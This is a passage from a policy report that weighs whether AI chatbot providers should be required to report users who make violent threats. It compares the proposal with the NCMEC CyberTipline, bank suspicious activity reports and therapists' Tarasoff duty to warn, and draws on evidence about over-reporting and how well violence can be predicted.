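- About 3,000 concerned other uses, such as grooming through chat.

In total, about 182,000 reports concerned people who made, altered or possessed such material, or tried to. That is around an eighth of the headline figure, and a better measure of how often people misuse AI in this way. It is still an upper limit on how many such cases police could pursue, since some of those reports will also have lacked a location or a name.

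AI companies have been poor reporters in other respects. NCMEC named twelve companies that sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to establish jurisdiction in more than half of them. Four were AI businesses or divisions: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. NCMEC says that Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026, so companies seem able to fix the problem after a complaint. Investigators who don't know that an image is synthetic may also spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist, yet companies rarely use the form's option to mark a file as AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000.

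### What the Stanford researchers found

The main evidence on how the system works in practice is still the 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory. They interviewed 66 people, including 15 current and former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff, eight people with experience in American law enforcement and five from foreign forces, as well as prosecutors, defence lawyers, civil servants and campaigners. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where they watched an analyst process reports.

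The volume of reports overwhelmed the police. One task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year. But the study's central finding was that officers could not tell which reports mattered. One interviewee compared choosing between them to holding up a finger to feel the wind. Two reports may each describe a person uploading a single image, with nothing to show that only one of them will lead to a man who is abusing a child. One investigation that began with a single uploaded image ended in five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Officers try to compensate by looking for names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers.

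Poor reports make the guessing harder. Companies leave fields blank or fill them in wrongly, and many do not tick the box for memes. Some memes technically meet the legal definition of CSAM even though people share them as jokes or in outrage, and an officer may need several minutes to close each one. Because of court rulings on searches, officers generally get a warrant before opening a file that nobody at the company has viewed, and the file may turn out to be a meme. One local officer said 90% of the reports reaching his desk were "garbage", although his task force had already screened them. An officer in a better-resourced department thought very few were unusable, so what counts as garbage depends partly on how much time a department has.

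Police also complained that some platforms mark sextortion reports as urgent even when the offender is in West Africa and local police can do little beyond helping the victim. Officers put other work aside to respond to urgent reports. They suspected companies of using the label to shift the blame in case the victim came to harm. If they were right, this is a clear case of defensive reporting.

Companies seldom learn what happened to their reports. Law enforcement can send feedback through NCMEC's software but rarely has the time. NCMEC is reluctant to give written advice on good reporting because it fears that defence lawyers will portray the companies as agents of the government. One platform, for example, had been automatically submitting many files that its AI tool had wrongly identified as CSAM. NCMEC had written to the company about the problem, but so politely that the employee in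 charge did not realise how serious it was until NCMEC was about to name the company publicly.

Estimates in the study suggest that between 5% and 7.6% of task force reports lead to an arrest. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child who was being blackmailed. These are rough figures from a few people, and it isn't obvious what a good rate would be. A report can be useful without an arrest, and many of those interviewed thought the CyberTipline was enormously valuable. They also believed that investigating reports more fully would uncover more abuse, but nobody has tested this.

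The study is good evidence of what goes wrong, but weaker evidence of how often. Only about a quarter of the people the researchers approached agreed to talk. Nearly all the American officers specialised in crimes against children, and the platforms that took part were making some effort. The researchers think relying on specialist officers led them to understate the difficulties, and the mix of platforms probably did too.

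Several of the study's recommendations were soon carried out, though most were already in progress. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) includes among them the longer preservation period and a free reporting guide from the Tech Coalition, an industry group whose cheapest membership costs $10,000 a year. The REPORT Act also gave NCMEC's contractors the immunity described above, which should make cloud companies more willing to work with NCMEC. Without cloud services, NCMEC had found it harder to use machine learning to sort files.

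The quality of the reports still depends on companies' goodwill. In March 2026, Shehan was asking Congress to pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would require companies to provide better information, particularly about the identity and location of victims. In 2024, Pfefferkorn listed among the work still to be done research on what happens after reports reach the police, such as how many they investigate and how many end in prosecution. Congress has been expanding the duty to report without that research, so it doesn't know how much each additional report contributes.

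### Where a threat in a conversation differs

Much of this reporting system works because the material itself is illegal. A reviewer who opens an abuse image can usually see the apparent offence without knowing who the user is or what they intend to do next, so "actual knowledge" is a fairly workable trigger for the duty to report. With a chatbot user's violent messages, the reviewer can read every word and still not know whether anyone is in danger. A law that copied the phrase would have to specify whether a company must report once it knows about the messages or only once it knows that someone is in danger.

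Hash matching has no equivalent for threats. It saves labour because abuse images circulate for years, so one person's judgment of an image can be applied to many copies. People who describe violence to a chatbot mostly write new sentences. Even when two users type the same sentence, an analyst's judgment of the first is little help in assessing the second. Someone has to assess each conversation separately, so the work grows with the number of users.

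Cheon and colleagues point out that companies must report CSAM "without regard to imminence", whereas the rules for counselling and private messages generally allow disclosure only when there is a serious and often imminent risk. A three-month delay would make a warning about an attack next week useless. The same delay in handling a CSAM report may leave a child in danger, but the report can still lead to a conviction because the image remains evidence of a crime for as long as somebody preserves it.

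Within the CyberTipline, the closest parallels to reporting dangerous AI users are enticement and trafficking cases, which companies have had to report since 2024. Companies find these cases harder because they often have to infer the crime from messages. The reporting form had no structured field for chats when Grossman and colleagues did their interviews. One platform employee told staff to keep personal interpretation out of their reports, but made an exception for trafficking because the signs were so subjective, and asked for cautious wording in those cases. Congress apparently anticipated the difficulty, since it invited NCMEC in the REPORT Act to issue guidelines on recognising both crimes. Unlike an adult who entices a child online, however, a user who tells a chatbot about wanting to shoot someone may not have committed a crime.

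## How do bank suspicious activity reports work?

Banks, too, must report people who may not have committed a crime. Like the people who review chatbot conversations, bank staff have to judge what someone is doing from a partial record. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

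Banks' duty to report suspicious activity comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. Section 5318(g) of title 31 lets the Treasury Secretary require reports of "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". A Treasury regulation, 31 CFR § 1020.320, sets out what banks must do.

### From an alert to a filed report

Suppose the owner of a small landscaping business usually pays in a few cheques a month. One week the account receives six transfers of $1,500 from strangers, and the owner sends nearly all the money abroad. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert because this activity is unusual for the account.

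Most alerts do not lead to a SAR. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts.

An analyst then looks through the account's history and may ask the owner what the money is for. The owner may have sold some equipment, or may be a "money mule", someone who moves stolen money for others, sometimes without knowing it.

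The bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of three things, according to the text of the regulation in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise criminal money.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

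The third ground is the broadest, and probably the one that applies to the landscaper. The bank only has to find the transfers strange and be unable to explain them, without working out which crime they might involve.

The words "has reason to suspect" make this duty stricter than the one for child sexual abuse material, which applies only when a company has actual knowledge. A bank can break the rule by overlooking facts that should have made it suspicious, even if none of its staff suspected anything. Banks must also run programmes to detect suspicious activity, so they cannot avoid the duty by not looking.

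The transactions, including attempted ones, must total at least $5,000, though a bank may report smaller sums voluntarily. In the examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists the bank regulators' own overlapping rules. These require a SAR for a crime by a bank insider whatever the amount, and for other crimes involving $25,000 or more even if the bank has no suspect.

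If the bank decides to file, it enters names, dates and amounts in the form's fixed fields and writes a narrative explaining why it found the activity odd. An investigator could not tell this from the amounts alone.

A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts that call for one, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still under way, the bank must also phone a law enforcement agency at once. A law about imminent violence would depend almost entirely on immediate calls like these.

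The bank keeps the supporting documents for five years and must give them to law enforcement on request. Congress might not be able to copy this arrangement for chatbot conversations, which may have stronger constitutional protection than bank records.

### Secrecy and immunity

The bank may not tell the landscaper that it has filed a SAR. If someone subpoenas the report for a lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and must inform FinCEN. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four bank regulators in September, gives three reasons for the secrecy. Disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and put the people who file reports in danger.

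The ban on disclosure covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. The bank may discuss the transfers with the owner, warn about money mule schemes, or explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may do so even if a knowledgeable customer could guess that a SAR exists. Under a similar rule, an AI provider could tell a user why it had closed an account but could not disclose any report to the police.

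This secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct, because innocent customers cannot dispute a report they don't know about. Cheon and colleagues want AI providers to tell users about a referral once the danger has passed, which would be illegal for a bank.

A customer cannot successfully sue a bank over the report. The statute, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield*, provides that a financial institution and its staff "shall not be liable to any person" for reporting a possible violation or for failing to tell the customer. The quoted passage does not mention good faith, whereas the immunity for reports of child sexual abuse material has exceptions for malice and recklessness.

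### Reports that need no suspicion

Banks also file currency transaction reports (CTRs), which require no judgment about the customer. If someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank generally files a CTR, even if the customer is a supermarket banking its takings. FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs in the 2025 fiscal year, more than four for every SAR.

A fixed dollar threshold is easy to apply but can become outdated. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of these reports in every year since 2014.

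Raising the dollar threshold for reporting reduces suspicious activity reports (SARs) less than currency transaction reports (CTRs). GAO cited a FinCEN analysis estimating that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer CTRs but only 21% fewer SARs.

People can also learn a fixed reporting threshold and stay below it. Splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a currency transaction report is a crime called structuring, and banks report it in suspicious activity reports. These reports included more than 900,000 instances in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Bank representatives told GAO that some customers structure deposits simply because they dislike giving personal information.

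A rule that made AI providers report every conversation containing certain words would work much like the currency transaction report (CTR) requirement. It would be simple to enforce, but most of the people it caught would be harmless, and anyone who knew the words could use others.

### How useful are the reports?

FinCEN counted 4.3 million SAR filings in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The different twelve-month periods cannot explain most of the gap between the two 2025 totals, but both sources show filings rising.

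The reports can look very useful or almost useless, depending on what one counts. Investigators usually count how many of their cases involved a report, as the IRS (2026) does in its figures on criminal tax investigations. Banks count how many of their reports drew a response, which is also the Bank Policy Institute's approach.

| Who produced the figure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Its criminal investigations that began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% |
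| IRS | Its criminal investigations whose main subject appeared in a SAR, fiscal 2025 | Nearly 80% |
| FinCEN, on the FBI's work | Active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR, fiscal 2025 | From 15.1% (international terrorism) to 47.6% (organised drug crime) |
| FinCEN | Survey respondents who said the data helped them find new leads | 90% of about 1,400 |
| Bank Policy Institute | SARs that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, 2017 | Median of 4% |
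| GAO | CTRs filed in fiscal 2014–2023 that law enforcement opened through FinCEN's portal | 5.4% |

These results are consistent. If a few thousand investigations each use several reports, most investigations can involve a report even though most of the millions of reports are never used.

Each figure has weaknesses. A link between a suspect and a SAR does not mean that the SAR helped. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025, but some of those arrests would have happened anyway. FinCEN also warns that its survey had a low response rate and that nobody checked whether people who didn't respond held different views.

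The Bank Policy Institute represents banks that want lighter rules, and its 4% figure comes only from the institutions that kept records of inquiries. The figure also probably understates how often investigators use SARs, because they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

GAO is the most independent of the four, but its 5.4% figure covers CTRs, most of which describe lawful business. Investigators probably open a larger share of SARs. Counting opened reports is also an imperfect way to measure use, because one click can download thousands of reports that nobody reads, and an investigator can see the key facts on a search page without being recorded as opening the report.

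To produce better figures, agencies would have to record which reports changed the course of a case, and few do. In 2022 GAO found that the Justice Department's first annual statistics on how agencies use the reports left out two agencies that did track some uses. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) still called for better information on whether federal efforts work.

### The "crying wolf" model

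*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, offers an explanation for why more reports might give the police less information. In its model, a bank monitors transactions and receives an imperfect signal about whether each one is money laundering. The government cannot investigate everything, so it uses the bank's reports to choose targets. If it later discovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank cannot prove afterwards that the transaction had looked innocent, so it can be fined for an honest misjudgment as well as for carelessness.

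A simplified version shows the effect of the fine. Let *p* be the probability, in the bank's view, that a transaction is laundering. Let *q* be the chance that the government would later discover it, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. Staying silent costs the bank *p* × *q* × *F* on average, so it saves money by filing whenever

*p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*).

Suppose a report costs a bank $200 to file, and the government discovers one in ten of the laundering cases that banks don't report. If the fine for each discovered case is $100,000, the bank files when it sees more than a 2% chance of laundering. If the fine is $10 million, it files when the chance is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The bank knows no more about its customers under the higher fine, but it reports many more people who are almost certainly innocent. If it reported everyone, its reports would not help the government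 decide whom to investigate.

Abolishing the fine would not help, because the bank would have little reason to monitor transactions. Takáts recommends reducing excessive fines and charging banks a fee for each report. The fee raises *c* in the formula, so the bank holds back its weakest reports but still has a reason to send the strong ones.

Takáts found the American evidence of the time consistent with the model. Recent evidence partly fits it too, since penalties for failing to comply can be very large and filings have risen in each of the last three fiscal years. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank, and fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). But more fraud or better bank software might also explain the rise in filings.

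Banks also seem to do more than the rules require. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat this as an obligation to review a customer again after each SAR, as FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) acknowledges. When FinCEN (2025) announced the FAQ, John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said SARs should not be "overwhelming the system with noise".

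This is reasonable evidence of defensive reporting, but the model's more important prediction is that the extra reports make the whole set less informative. Testing that would require yearly data on the share of SARs that are useful, which don't seem to exist. The Bank Policy Institute's 4% figure covers a single year.

The prediction may also fit SARs less well than it seems to. In the story, the villagers stop coming because every false alarm means a wasted trip. But investigators often use SARs as an archive to search rather than as alarms to answer. The IRS searched Bank Secrecy Act data in 94% of its criminal cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of its investigations started there. An investigator who searches for a suspect's name doesn't have to read a weak report about somebody else, so that report isn't a distraction, though the bank still spends money on it and the customer still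 loses some privacy.

Somebody would have to read each report of imminent violence promptly and decide whether to send officers. Takáts's warning therefore applies more strongly to AI providers than to the banks for which he developed it. A large fine for each missed attacker could lead providers to file thousands of doubtful reports, making the urgent ones harder to find.

### Regulators have begun to ease the pressure to file

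FinCEN and the bank regulators have moved partway towards Takáts's advice. In October 2025 guidance, they confirmed that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, or separately review a customer after filing. They also confirmed that a transaction close to $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect an attempt to evade the rules. This slightly reduces the burden on a bank that sees nothing wrong and decides not to file.

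In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the programme. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* notes that FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. In Takáts's terms, the change would reduce the expected penalty for honestly missing a suspicious transaction while leaving banks with a reason to keep monitoring. None of these measures includes a fee for reports.

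The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in July to match the other agencies' April proposals, and Morrison Foerster still described all of them as proposals in late October. The duty to file SARs has not changed. Its trigger, $5,000 minimum and deadlines are in a regulation that the Treasury last amended in 2011.

If the proposals take effect, they will test the model better than current evidence does. Takáts would expect banks to file fewer weak reports but nearly as many useful ones.

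### What a financial intelligence unit adds

A financial intelligence unit such as FinCEN is a national body that collects reports from many institutions and makes them available to investigators. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN.

The landscaper's SAR might be useless by itself, but a later report could make it useful. Suppose that a year later another bank reports a restaurant worker who sent money to the same foreign account. An investigator who searches for that account could find both reports and see that they may belong to one scheme, which neither bank could have seen alone.

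FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool, and some federal agencies also search the data through their own systems. Together they ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. In every federal judicial district, the IRS leads or takes part in a review team that looks through the reports for leads and assigns them to agencies. FinCEN can also ask banks whether they hold accounts for a suspect. It made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects that year and received 64,259 positive responses.

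The clearest evidence that pooling reports helps comes from FinCEN's annual awards for law enforcement. The 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated involved 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of 437 reports per case. Agencies nominate their best cases, so pooling may usually help less than these examples suggest.

GAO's audit shows that some reports become useful only after several years. Law enforcement had opened 5.7% of currency transaction reports within three years of filing and 7.6% within nine. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of reports, but some investigators did want old records.

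A large pool of reports also produces accidental matches. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened 52% of the currency transaction reports (CTRs) that named more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs, partly because a report with more names turns up in more searches. Some officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that reports with many names were hard to interpret and likely to produce false positives.

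Canadian banks send their reports to FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit. A bank reports a transaction of any size when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion. The police cannot search FINTRAC's database. Its analysts compare the reports and pass specified information to the police when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it would be relevant to an investigation or prosecution. The police can send FINTRAC information about a suspect, but FINTRAC decides whether the legal test for disclosure is met.

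The Canadian design better protects people who appear only in weak reports, because the police may never see their names, but the American design makes it easier for an officer to find a connection that no analyst was looking for.

### Would reports about chatbot users gain value too?

Some people have proposed a central body to pool chatbot reports, but there seems to be no study of whether pooling would make the reports more useful. Pooling works for banks partly because launderers move money between institutions, so each bank sees only part of the scheme. Someone planning an attack might confide in a single chatbot, and the police, a school or a hospital would then be more likely than another AI company to have the missing information.

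In the Tumbler Ridge case, comparing a report from OpenAI with police records would have been more useful than comparing it with reports from Google or Anthropic. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so even if the police had only stored the report at first, an officer called to the house later might have found it.

However, the central body can combine reports only if it knows that they concern the same person. Banks verify their customers' identities, and a CTR includes a name, an address and a taxpayer number. A chatbot account may have little more than an email address. OpenAI missed Van Rootselaar's second account among its own records, and matching users across several companies would be even harder.

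Chatbot reports would also become less useful over time. A record of a bank transfer stays accurate, and its meaning may become clearer as other transfers come to light. But a violent message becomes a weaker guide each year to what its author will do, and it may have been fiction or a passing mood in the first place. If the pool kept the report, an officer searching for the author's name years later, perhaps after a traffic stop, could find an alarming report about someone who was never dangerous.

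Pooling information would probably help most with people who make similar threats on several services, or who move to another chatbot after one company bans them. American law already lets banks share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, and more than 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025. AI providers could similarly share information about a small number of serious cases without sending every worrying conversation to a permanent government database.

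## When must clinicians warn or report?

Clinicians' duty to warn or report is the existing duty that most resembles what people now want from AI providers. A therapist may have to act before any violence has happened, knowing little more than what a patient has said in confidence. In the United States, this duty dates from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

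### The Tarasoff case

Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police, first orally and then by letter. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The director of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody try to detain Poddar again. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share a flat with him near her home. He killed Tarasoff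 on 27 October, after she returned.

These were her parents' allegations. The trial judge had dismissed their lawsuit before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the parents would have a valid claim if the allegations were true.

Most proposals for AI companies would require them to tell the police about dangerous users. Moore told the police about Poddar, but the officers believed Poddar when they talked to him, and he later killed Tarasoff.

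### What the court required

The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim against such danger". The same duty applies to a therapist who fails to see the danger but should have seen it by the standards of the profession. People often call this a "duty to warn", but therapists can also meet it in other ways. Depending on the case, reasonable care might mean warning the victim or someone likely to tell her, calling the police, or doing something else.

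American courts do not usually require people to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers. They make an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim. In *Tarasoff*, the court decided that the therapists' relationship with Poddar, their patient, was enough, even though they had none with Tarasoff. It drew on older cases in which doctors had to compensate people who caught an infection from a patient because the doctor had missed the disease or not warned the family. Pending lawsuits may settle whether an AI provider has a comparable relationship with its users. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) thinks it could.

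The court found that the police had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff, so they did not have to warn her. Californian law also protected both the officers and the therapists from claims that they should have kept Poddar locked up. Moore could therefore be liable because nobody had warned Tarasoff, even though he had tried to have Poddar detained, while the officers who had released Poddar could not.

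The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists need only show the skill normal in their profession. It also thought that mistaken predictions matter less when they lead to a warning than when they lead to confinement, and called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives that might be saved. But it did not want therapists to disclose threats routinely, because patients carry out few of the many threats they make. It said therapists should disclose a threat only when necessary, and as discreetly as possible.

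That argument depends on the warning doing the patient little harm. A discreet call to Tarasoff's parents would have harmed Poddar much less than a visit from armed officers, so the argument is weaker for a duty solely to call the police.

Two of the judges who disagreed with the majority raised objections that also apply to AI providers. Justice Mosk accepted the claim only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He rejected liability for therapists who should have predicted violence but didn't, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it. The CyberTipline law requires actual knowledge, which is close to Mosk's position, while the banks' "reason to suspect" standard is closer to the majority's. Justice Clark, in dissent, feared that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that more people would be hurt as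 a result.

### How California narrowed the duty and Washington widened it

California's legislature limited the *Tarasoff* ruling in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a psychotherapist is not liable for failing to predict a patient's violence or protect someone from it unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". This mostly removed liability for danger a therapist should have recognized but didn't. Without such a threat, the therapist is not liable for missing other warning signs, even ones most colleagues would have noticed.

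The statute also protects therapists from a lawsuit if they make reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. For years it was unclear whether they could do something else instead, such as admitting the patient to hospital. According to *Back to the Past in California*, a legal history in a psychiatry journal, the 1985 law was meant to make warning one route to immunity, not the only one. In 2013 the legislature changed "warn and protect" to "protect". But notifying the victim and the police is still the surest protection from a lawsuit, so a cautious therapist has a reason to do it even when treatment alone might work better.

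The courts have interpreted the word "communicated" broadly. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the appeals court held that the duty could arise even though the therapist had heard about the threat from the patient's father, not from the patient.

California has since added a true reporting duty. A therapist who hears a serious threat against an identifiable victim must give the patient's name to the local police within 24 hours, according to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide for family therapists. The state uses these reports to bar the patients from having guns. The same threat can therefore trigger both this duty and the separate duty to protect the intended victim.

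Lior notes that ten of the other states that recognise the duty rely on court rulings instead of a statute. In the 17 permissive states, therapists may break a confidence but don't have to.

This discretion may not protect therapists as well as it seems to. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* reviewed 70 appeals from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts for plaintiffs. Courts sent another 17 cases back for further proceedings, and seven of those came from states whose statutes only permitted a warning. Clinicians seemed safest where the statute required one, perhaps because they could show that they had complied. Seven cases are weak evidence, and a review of appeals misses claims that settled, but the figures suggest that clinicians seldom lost these cases.

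Washington's Supreme Court took the opposite approach to California's in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). Jan DeMeerleer had seen a psychiatrist as an outpatient for about nine years. He had sometimes talked about suicide and about killing people, but had never told the psychiatrist that he wanted to harm his former partner, Rebecca Schiering, or her children. In 2010 he killed Schiering and one of her sons, and then himself. The court held that the psychiatrist had to take reasonable care to protect any foreseeable victim, even someone the patient had never threatened or named. It left a jury to decide whether Schiering and her children were foreseeable victims. Washington had a statute much like California's, but the court read it as covering involuntary commitment, not ordinary outpatient care.

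A therapist in California can usually tell from what the patient said whether the duty applies, but one in Washington may find out only after someone has died, when a jury decides whether the victim was foreseeable. An AI provider under a rule like Washington's would face the same uncertainty about every troubling conversation it had stored.

### When clinicians may break a confidence

Canada's leading case, *Smith v. Jones* (1999), concerns permission to disclose a danger rather than a duty to do so. "Jones", who was charged with aggravated sexual assault, saw a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer and described a plan to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in a particular part of Vancouver. The conversation came under solicitor-client privilege, which Canadian courts protect more strongly than almost any other confidence. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge would not hear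 about the danger, he asked the courts to let him disclose it.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed that he could. It set out three factors for deciding when public safety outweighs the privilege:

- There is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group.
- The risk is of serious bodily harm or death.
- The danger is imminent.

The court applied these factors flexibly. Sex workers in one neighbourhood were a specific enough group, although Jones had not named anyone. A threat could be imminent without a set date, as long as it created a sense of urgency. The court also limited the disclosure to what was necessary to protect the public. It did not decide that a psychiatrist who stayed silent would be liable.

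The American health privacy rule has a similar exception, 45 CFR § 164.512(j). It lets clinicians disclose patient information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to a person or the public. They may tell anyone reasonably able to help, including the target. The rule presumes good faith if the clinician relies on actual knowledge, or on a credible account from someone who appears to know the facts. Like the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, it permits disclosure without requiring it, so any duty to disclose must come from state law.

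### How well can clinicians predict violence?

Clinicians predict violence better than the professional bodies told the court in 1976, but still not very well. *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed 357 patients whom staff in a psychiatric emergency department thought likely to become violent, and compared each with another patient of the same age, race, sex and admission status. Over six months, 53% of the patients who had worried staff were violent, against 36% of the others. Predictions about women were no better than chance. The researchers counted any incident in which a patient laid hands on someone or threatened them with a weapon, so the results are weak evidence of how well clinicians can predict killings.

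*Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* (Whiting, Mallett and colleagues, 2023), a more recent English study, shows how many people who later become violent clinicians fail to identify. It used the records of 1,145 people whom two specialist services assessed between 2012 and 2018. In the year after their assessment, 131 of them committed violence that led to a police record or involved a weapon or an injury. The study compared the clinicians' original judgments with OxMIV, a statistical tool that uses facts such as age, past violent crime and drug misuse. The table gives exact counts for the clinicians and approximate counts for the tool, calculated from its published accuracy.

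| | Clinicians | OxMIV |
|---|---|---|
| People identified as a risk | 167 | About 440 |
| Identified, and later violent | 52 | About 93 |
| Identified, but not violent | 115 | About 345 |
| Violent, but not identified | 79 | About 38 |

The clinicians missed 60% of the people who became violent, and more than two thirds of the people they flagged were not violent that year. Some of those may have been peaceful because the service helped them. The tool identified many more of the violent patients but raised three times as many false alarms. Whiting and colleagues recommend using it to offer extra help that does no harm, where a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary appointment. Their results would not justify giving all 440 names to the police.

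Violence was also fairly common among these patients, at 11%. If clinicians with the same error rates assessed a population in which only 1% became violent, fewer than 4% of the people they identified would turn out to be violent, compared with 31% in the study. Even among psychiatric patients, the rate of lethal violence is far below 1%.

More research on prediction tools hasn't solved the problem. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure hospitals. Researchers usually score such tools by the chance that they rank a person who became violent above one who did not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool would score 1. The four tools with enough good data to combine scored between 0.64 and 0.72. All but one of the 50 studies had a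 high risk of bias, and few reported the number of false alarms.

Statistical methods seem to predict violence better than unaided clinical judgment. *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses* found that a statistical procedure produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than clinicians in a psychiatric emergency room. Some clinical errors may come from stereotypes. *Correlates of accuracy in the assessment of psychiatric inpatients' risk of violence* found that judgments emphasising gender and race or ethnicity were more often wrong.

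Even these clinicians, who had met their patients, made many mistakes, which supports Diab's doubts about predicting violence from chats alone.

### Did duty-to-warn laws lead to more killings?

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested Clark's fear that the duty would increase violence. States adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, so Edwards could compare changes in homicide rates between states with and without a mandatory duty. The fixed-effects model removes lasting differences between states, such as a consistently higher murder rate in one state. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%, and suggested that patients who feared exposure went without treatment that would have prevented violence.

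If the rate is per 100,000 people, as is usual, this is a very large effect. In the US in 1990, with about 250 million people, it would have meant about 1,000 more killings a year if every state had such a law. To have an effect that large, the laws must have kept many dangerous people away from therapy or made therapy much less effective. We can't tell from homicide rates whether either happened, because they don't separate out killers who had avoided a therapist or hidden something from one.

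Other explanations are possible. Many states passed these laws in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine and gang violence were raising homicide much more in some places than others. A fixed-effects model does not control for changes that affect some states more than others. Econometricians have also shown since 2014 that such comparisons can be misleading when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades.

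The estimate also seems to have changed between drafts. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), written by a critic of the duty, gives the 9% figure for a draft from January 2010. Edwards reports that the published result held up under different versions of the model and under tests designed to expose a false finding, so it deserves serious attention, although it comes from a single study and the effect is implausibly large. The result is a reason to check whether a reporting duty would stop people from confiding in a therapist or a chatbot, but it is not good evidence that such a duty leads to more deaths.

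### New York's experiment with mass reporting

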